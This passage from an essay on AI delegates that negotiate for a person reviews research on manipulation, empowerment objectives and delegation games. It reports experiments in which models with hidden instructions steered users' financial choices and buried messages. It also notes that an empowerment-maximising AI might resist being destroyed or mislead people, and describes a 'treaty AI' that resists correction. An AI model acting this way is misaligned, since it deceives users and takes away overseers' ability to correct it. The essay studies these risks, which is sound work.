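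A delegate can do harm by accident even when it has no incentive to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but some drift continued, as it did even with random recommendations. The method is safe only if unintended influence rarely does harm. Political opinions might withstand such influence because people hear from many sides, but Nadia's feelings about B may not if she discusses them only with the delegate.

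Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. But developers can choose which parts of a person an AI should leave alone without saying what those parts should be like.

### Can anyone draw the line without values?

Christiano and Dai took part in an online debate about whether manipulation is a real category. It began when a writer compared corrigible AI to a messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers, listens to their criticism and is open about his plans, but whose followers might still drink cyanide if he thought it a good idea. In the writer's story, an AI offers people one improvement after another, and they gladly approve each one. They end up in permanent bliss without ever helping the wild animals that some of them cared about. The writer argued that such an AI could manipulate people while being completely open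 with them and believing it was helping. People do this to each other all the time, and an onlooker may call the same behaviour manipulative.

Christiano replied that the test is whether the AI is optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the human, regardless of the AI's own opinion of that behaviour. He said such optimisation is practically the central case that corrigibility should exclude. This is close to the reasoning behind cutting the arrow. A delegate that picks its words for their effect on Nadia's rating fails Christiano's test even if it sincerely believes A is best for her.

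The writer answered that an AI can't seek approval now without also choosing among effects on people, because many plans would win approval and each would change people differently. The writer gave the example of having to keep an infant alive in the wilderness without aiming at any other effect on it. The writer wouldn't know how to do this, since a carer inevitably shapes much of what a child becomes. Christiano saw no difficulty in the instruction itself, because choosing the action that gives the child the best chance of survival leaves nothing else to decide.

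Dai pointed out that the action that gives a user the best chance of survival may well involve manipulation. Suppose a user asks an AI to help her survive, and it converts her to a religion because a church would give her a support group. The people overseeing the AI might regard this as education, or wrongly think the user would. Dai saw no objective standard that separates manipulation from education or helpful information, so the overseers have to rely on their own views or their understanding of the user's. If they get it wrong, an AI that is trying to help her will manipulate her.

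Cutting the arrow would deal with Dai's case, because the AI would get no credit for survival that came from the user's new faith. But it would also get no credit for teaching her to swim. To allow the swimming lessons and forbid the conversion, somebody has to classify her religion, but not her knowledge of swimming, as delicate. Most people would agree with that, because they share a view about which beliefs a person should come to by herself. So Dai is right that values help to decide what the AI may influence. But these are values about how to treat people, and an atheist and a priest who disagree about the good life could both object to the conversion.

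The user could also decide for herself, since she knows whether she wants religious instruction. This is harder when an AI manages someone's whole life, because it will keep raising questions that she has never considered. A delegate that only sells shops has little occasion to convert anyone, and the writer who started the debate came to think that limiting an AI's abilities and confining it to a narrow field would considerably reduce the risk of manipulation.

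### What the measurements show

Researchers have started to measure manipulation before agreeing on a definition. In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By this definition, manipulation always causes "process harm", even when it changes nobody's mind. It causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A developer who checks only for process harm therefore doesn't need a view of what is good for the user.

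One of their tasks resembles Nadia's choice. People divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, while others read cards that favoured one. In one version the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other it was told not to deceive people or invent facts. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the model told not to deceive, and 35% after reading the cards.

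The researchers counted tactics only in conversations about public policy. The model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the secret goal. People tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the story of the ruined seller might not even work.

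The small gap between 65% and 62% is worrying for Nadia because it suggests that a ban on manipulative tactics could remove most of the tactics and leave the delegate almost as able to influence her. Some of that influence is harmless, since people may have learned more about the funds from a conversation than from cards. But even the better-behaved model was pursuing a hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. So the rule should forbid hidden objectives as well as particular tactics.

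The influence of authority may be harder to ban. In an experiment with 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that manipulative messages had the strongest and longest-lasting effects when they appealed to authority. Nadia hired her delegate for its expertise, so its recommendations will carry some authority even if it words them plainly.

A rule against manipulation also has to change what models do. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios, with instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. Its definition of manipulation includes withholding information in ways that undermine an informed decision. In the task closest to a delegate's work, the model sorted 20 emails for a product manager while secret instructions from the company discouraged it from passing on certain messages, such as billing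 complaints. When the instructions allowed manipulation, four of the models buried those messages more often than others, by 25 to 72 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried a message. When the instructions forbade manipulation, the difference was below 6 points for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, for which it was still about 20.

That is encouraging, but the effect of the instructions varied widely between tasks. When a model had to argue for a false claim, the instructions made almost no difference to how far it moved the jurors. When it answered a customer's questions about a product, the quality of the product mattered much more than the instructions, because a model selling a defective product has more to hide. Good behaviour in one task also didn't predict good behaviour in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different tasks was 0.055,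 where 1 would mean the same order every time, and the model that manipulated most in the debate did so least when selling. Penalties sometimes worked well. In a bargaining game, a fine larger than any possible gain from lying almost eliminated lies from every model but Llama. These models are no longer the newest, but a developer would still be unwise to certify a delegate for selling shops because it had behaved well with email.

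### How much agreement a rule needs

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to count manipulative tactics. On clear examples, it agreed with experts 94.8% of the time. On harder replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with lay raters 57.3% of the time. Experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance on a small sample of these harder replies, scoring −0.046 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed slightly more with the language model, at 0.15.

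Many useful rules have unclear boundaries like this. Financial regulators prohibit market manipulation although, according to Carroll and colleagues, nobody has given a consistent account of why some trading practices are legal and others aren't. American law, unlike British law, requires proof of intent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. For Nadia, a rule that reliably stopped invented deadlines, guilt trips and concealed commissions would be well worth having, even if people kept arguing about the ruined seller.

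But unclear cases usually cause more trouble in training than in law. Suppose a developer penalises every reply that the judge flags while still rewarding high ratings from users. The delegate will learn to avoid the obvious tactics, and any influence that still raises its ratings will be the kind the judge misses. Models trained on user feedback have already learned to behave badly only with the few users who would reward it. Agreement on clear cases is therefore enough for a delegate that gains little by influencing Nadia, but much less reassuring for one whose training depends on her ratings. This is a good reason to combine the rule with some way of removing the reward for influencing her.

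### The cost of saying nothing

A delegate that tries to avoid manipulating Nadia by simply saying as little as possible can leave her worse off. If she is about to take A because she has never heard of present value, a silent delegate lets her give up $27,000 without knowing it. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and the opposite vice as failing to offer helpful advice or letting a drunken guest drive home. Under the definition Zaman and colleagues use, the delegate's silence may even be manipulative, since withholding information can undermine an informed decision.

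Once the delegate speaks, it can't help influencing her. It could tell her that the buyer has a 99.5% chance of continuing to pay in any given year, or that the payments have a 9.5% chance of stopping within the 20 years. These are the same risk, because 1 − 0.995^20 is about 0.095, but the second sounds much worse. There is some evidence that patients are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. The delegate could give both figures, but it would still have to choose which to give first.

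The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberately choosing how to frame a choice can be manipulation even when some framing is unavoidable, though some writers disagree. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Similarly, Nadia's delegate will influence her whatever it says, but it can choose its words for reasons unrelated to the answer it favors. For example, it could always give yearly and total risks in a random order, or use a format she chose before any offers came in. An auditor could check this without knowing which offer is better for her.

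A fixed format doesn't determine which facts to include. A delegate convinced that B is better might leave out the risk of default so that Nadia reaches the conclusion it thinks is right. Everything it told her would be true, and she would reason well from it, but the delegate would still have made the decision for her. To avoid this, the delegate has to include facts that count against its own recommendation.

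### Failures that remain

Of the four ways Nadia could come to approve a bad sale, the rule deals best with false reports. It also covers approval the delegate wins by frightening her, except in the disputed cases. It covers hasty approval only if the delegate causes the haste. False urgency is one of Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics, so the delegate may not invent a deadline, but it may tell Nadia that A expires tonight if that is true. If Nadia is simply impatient, nobody has manipulated her, and any waiting period has to come from another rule.

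The rule doesn't stop the delegate from acting on calm, informed approval. If Nadia has thought for a month and wants to put $200,000 into her brother's restaurant, the delegate can sell to A without breaking the rule. It may warn her first, since a relevant warning based on evidence isn't manipulation. It may even warn her every morning. The encyclopedia says that continuing to offer sound arguments to someone who has made clear that they don't want them is too much influence, but doesn't seem to be manipulation. If Nadia tells the delegate to stop, a delegate that follows her wishes will stop. If she says nothing, it has to weigh her irritation against how bad losing the money would be for her, and it can't judge that harm from a rule against manipulation.

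## Can a delegate secure options and resources without deciding what they are for?

Neither Nadia nor her delegate knows whether she will need cash or income at 60. The delegate could try to leave her with as many choices and as much money as possible, and let her decide later what they are for. Parents who save for a child do something similar, since they don't need to know whether the money will pay for medical school or a boat. If a delegate can work this way, it can serve Nadia's interests without any view of what they are, and step 4 is wrong.

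### Measuring how much a person controls

Some researchers have turned this idea into an objective called empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. The measure is the mutual information between action and outcome:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action).

H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The formula gives how much less uncertain we are about the outcome once we know what the person did.

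Suppose Nadia is equally likely to name buyer A or buyer B. If her delegate always sells to the buyer she names, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If it sells to the other buyer 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If it sells to A whatever she says, she has none, even if she would have chosen A. If it finds two more buyers and always sells to the one she names, and she is equally likely to name any of the four, she has 2 bits.

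The formula doesn't require anyone to judge which offer is good, but it also doesn't account for whether new offers are worth having. The original version, from 2005, is calculated with whatever mix of actions gives the highest figure, so it would count offers of $1 and $2 as fully as A and B. A later version, effective empowerment, uses the choices a person tends to make instead. This excludes the very low offers, but the delegate then protects only the options that suit Nadia's present habits.

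### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed empowerment as a way to help people whose goals an assistant can't reliably infer. In one simulation, four blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from a shortlist of two always succeeded when the true goal was on the list, but succeeded 55% of the time when it wasn't, because it sometimes parked a block on the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

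Twenty people then tried to land a spacecraft in a game with help from an AI copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. The bonus was a small addition to a reward for landing in the right place, so the designers had already told the copilot a good deal about what the players wanted. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and kept people from landing.

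An owner who hasn't sold her shop can still sell to anyone, just as a spacecraft that hasn't landed can still go anywhere. A delegate that focused only on Nadia's options might therefore never sell the shop. But cash would also give her options, so the delegate has to compare the options she would gain from a sale with those she would lose.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in a more complex cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant and a simulated cook scored 91 points. An assistant that inferred the cook's goals scored 39, and one that moved at random scored 69. They also proved that, over a long enough period,

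√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. Raising a person's empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward she can expect on average.

The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. That is already an assumption about what people want, and it is false for Nadia, who is much less likely to want to give the shop away than to sell it. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Many of the best things in life close off other options, and a delegate that only counts options would treat each of them as a loss.

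### From grids to language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable code and much more when making a real choice, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the next words became hard to guess. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to an ordinary assistant limited to short suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%).

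A delegate trained like this would fill in Nadia's forms and stop at the choice between A and B, as she would want. But some important decisions are easy to predict. If nearly everyone in Nadia's position takes the cash, the delegate could easily guess "sell to A" and might complete the sale as if it were filling in her postcode. Nadia couldn't undo the sale the way a programmer can delete a bad suggestion.

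Empowerment can also measure the agent's control rather than the user's. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to estimate how capable an AI agent is, and they link it to reward by again assuming that rewards are evenly distributed. A high score means that the agent has a lot of influence over events, which might worry Nadia.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's power by the goals they could achieve. An AI that used their measure would need to know how people behave when they have various goals, but not which goals they actually have. For each possible goal, it estimates the person's chance of achieving it. It then squares the chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Squaring favours reliability, so two certain options count for more than two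 that depend on a coin toss. (The full measure also discounts goals that take longer to reach.)

Suppose Nadia's chances are as follows.

| Possible goal | If she sells to A | If she sells to B |
|---|---|---|
| Put money into her brother's restaurant | 100% | 50% |
| Have a steady income until she is 60 | 50% | 90% |
| Work part-time while her mother is ill | 50% | 90% |
| **Power, counting the first two goals** | 0.32 bits | 0.08 bits |
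| **Power, counting all three** | 0.58 bits | 0.90 bits |

Sale A gives Nadia more power when the list has two goals, but B does once the third is added. The measure treats every goal equally, so whoever writes the list strongly influences which sale scores higher. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list from what language models have learned about people in general, and they warn that a badly chosen list could lead to "wishful thinking". A general list is still much easier to write than an account of what is good for Nadia, as was the long list of features that helped obedient robots make sense of surprising orders.

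Their results are theoretical, but several are encouraging. For instance, if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI does best to ask for one confirmation and then obey. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the paper, cautiously concludes that such an objective may be safer than maximising people's utility directly. But the AI would probably stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about each other if the truth would leave them able to achieve less.

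An AI that increases one person's options can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower a user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant would have. Nadia's delegate could likewise give her more buyers to choose from by removing her co-owner's right to reject them. Counting her options can't determine whether it should, because that depends on what she owes him.

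### Gathering resources first

Christiano has relied on a similar idea on a much larger scale, named the strategy-stealing assumption in a 2019 post. If AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people with equally capable AI could copy any strategy those systems use to gain influence. People should therefore end up with about 99% of the influence. They must be able to decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

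If the assumption holds, a delegate can compete for Nadia without first deciding what is good for her. It can do whatever a ruthless investor's AI would do and give her the proceeds. For example, if she could sell B's payments to an investor at any time for their full value, B would be the better sale whatever her plans were, because she could turn $227,000 into cash, income or a restaurant.

A real investor would pay less, because the buyer might default and the payments are hard to resell. If the discount is more than about 12%, A raises more cash today. The delegate then has to choose between $200,000 that Nadia can spend on anything and a larger sum she can't easily access. To do that, it needs to know how likely she is to need the cash.

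Copying also works best for things that people can store. An AI whose only goal is to have as many resources as possible in 50 years can neglect everything else until then. But Nadia needs somewhere to live in the meantime, and her brother needs the money this year. If her delegate copied the AI's strategy exactly, she might be rich at 90 but have missed most of what she wanted the money for.

### Every deal sets a price

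This is harder when delegates bargain with one another, because each side gives up one thing to get another. Suppose a third buyer's delegate makes an offer, C, on condition that Nadia helps remove her co-owner's right to reject new partners.

| | Cash now | Monthly income for 20 years | Value today at 5% | Her co-owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | $200,000 | None | $200,000 | Pleased |
| Offer B | None | $1,500 | $227,000 | Doesn't mind |
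| Offer C | $110,000 | $800 | $231,000 | Furious |

No offer is best in every column. If the delegate takes C over A, it in effect decides that her co-owner's friendship is worth less than $31,000 to her, while taking A over C implies that it is worth more, unless she has some other reason to prefer A. The delegate also needs a rate for converting monthly income into cash. At 5% interest, each dollar of monthly income is worth about $152 in cash.

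The instruction to keep her options open doesn't set these rates. C gives her more money to spend but leaves her with one fewer friend, so somebody has to decide which loss of options is worse. This is a practical form of Dai's doubt that an AI can recognise resources without knowing what a person values.

However, Nadia can supply the rates herself. She might tell the delegate that she would give up $150 in cash for each extra dollar a month, and that it must not upset her co-owner for less than $40,000. The delegate would then reject C and take B. These two numbers are enough for this sale, so the delegate doesn't need a theory of the human good. The numbers reflect Nadia's own preferences, so the delegate would need them even if it understood perfectly what makes a life go well.

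But she can only price what she has thought of. If another buyer offers an extra $15,000 for the right to use her mother's name on the sign, the delegate has no price for it and must guess or ask. Being asked might also offend her, since some people don't think a friendship or a mother's name has a price. The delegate could refuse to trade those things, which would keep them safe but could rule out a deal she would have accepted.

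### Deals that close before she can answer

Asking takes time, and other people's delegates may not wait. If the buyer behind A wants an answer within two minutes and Nadia is asleep, her delegate can't keep all her options open, because accepting and refusing each close an option.

She could set limits in advance, such as the lowest price the delegate may accept without waking her. The delegate could also pay the buyer $500 to keep the offer open for a week. It would still have to judge whether a week to think is worth $500 to her, but a mistake would cost her only $500. Buying time is therefore a good way to protect her options, though it works only if the buyer agrees.

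The buyer may instead want a firm promise, which a delegate can't give while Nadia can overrule it. Commenters on *Corrigibility* discuss this problem using the example of a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. Neither party could rely on the AI if the other could correct it, so it would have to resist correction by both, which the commenter who describes it finds a bit scary. The suggested remedy is to make the AI answer to a court. A court could correct the AI even if enforcing the agreement directly would be too slow and expensive. Someone would then have to set up a court that both sides trusted.

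For a sale, Nadia can more simply make the promise herself by signing the transfer and leaving it in escrow with a lawyer, who must hand it to the buyer if $200,000 arrives within seven days. She can still correct or switch off her delegate, but neither of them can take back the document. *Treaty-Following AI* considers a different arrangement for states, in which AI agents follow their principals' instructions except where this would violate a particular treaty. A delegate built on the same principle would obey Nadia unless that meant breaking a contract she had signed.

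Making a promise means deliberately giving up an option, and the buyer may pay for that. If a firm "yes" raises A to $205,000, Nadia gets $5,000 for giving up the right to change her mind. The delegate can tell her the amount but needs her to say whether it is worth losing that right. For a small purchase, she can let the delegate decide, since little depends on the answer.

### Good delegates and bad outcomes

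A delegate with all the right prices can still leave its principal badly off. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood distinguish two ways this happens: failures of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, and failures of cooperation, in which agents work badly together even though each may be doing what its principal wants.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the coast road 2, but if both choose the motorway, congestion costs each of them 3. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so they both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the coast road, they would have got 8 between them instead of 6. If these values were exactly the passengers' own, neither passenger could complain that their car had disobeyed them.

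Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far worse. In some games, perfectly controlled agents have only one stable outcome, and it leaves their principals with almost none of what they could have gained. Suppose a chain will pay a high price for the whole shop, but only today. If Nadia's delegate and her co-owner's each hold out for the larger share, they will lose the sale. Letting the two delegates make binding promises might prevent this, but a better understanding of what is good for Nadia wouldn't.

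The paper shows that delegates that cooperate perfectly will reach a deal in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. To get the greatest total benefit, they must also correctly weigh each person's gains against other people's. If one delegate treats $10,000 as life-changing and the other treats it as trivial, the split will favour the first delegate's principal, even if the money matters equally to both principals.

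Since no delegate will have perfect prices, Nadia needs to know when an imperfect delegate is still worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions it can access. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. She expects to gain 2, so she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box before deciding for her. If he wanted what she wants, she would gain 2.33 on average. But he overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, at random, which reduces her average to 1.92, slightly less than she gets without him.

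A delegate's reach can make up for such faults. In another example, Bob and Alice agree about everything, but he has access to two good kinds of box that she can't get. Alice would earn 0.67 on average from a random box on her own list, while Bob would earn her 1.90 from one on his, so she would gain by using him even if he kept 1 for himself. Similarly, a delegate that finds Nadia ten more buyers may be worth having even if it slightly misjudges how much she dislikes waiting for money. But reach can also do harm, for example by taking her into fast, high-stakes negotiations she would never have entered alone.

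These examples assume ideal reasoners, which neither people nor language models are. But they show that, for one kind of decision, a delegate's prices needn't be perfect if its advantages outweigh its errors. Nadia can judge whether they do by what she wants, without first finding out what is good for her in some deeper sense.

### Unequal representatives

All of this works better for people whose delegates are as good as everyone else's. Kulveit doubts that most people will have such delegates, because those who can pay for more computing power will have stronger ones. In Project Deal, the stronger model already got better prices.

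Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than Nadia can, but Kulveit thinks AI will widen the gap. Companies now have to rely on human thinking, so Nadia can sometimes outwit the person she negotiates with. She has much less chance if her cheap model faces one that runs on as much computing power as the company chooses to buy. A company's AI systems can also share information and follow one plan, while it may be hard for millions of personal delegates, each with a different principal, to act together.

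This is a direct problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because Nadia can't copy a strategy that her delegate is too weak to carry out. A delegate that knew exactly what was good for her would know better what to ask for, but it would still lose the negotiation. Kulveit's objection therefore applies whether or not delegates judge people's interests, and no answer to the five-step argument would remove it. Kulveit thinks people will also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Such a state could give everyone a competent delegate or limit what the strongest delegates may do, but it would have to decide whose options to protect when they conflict.
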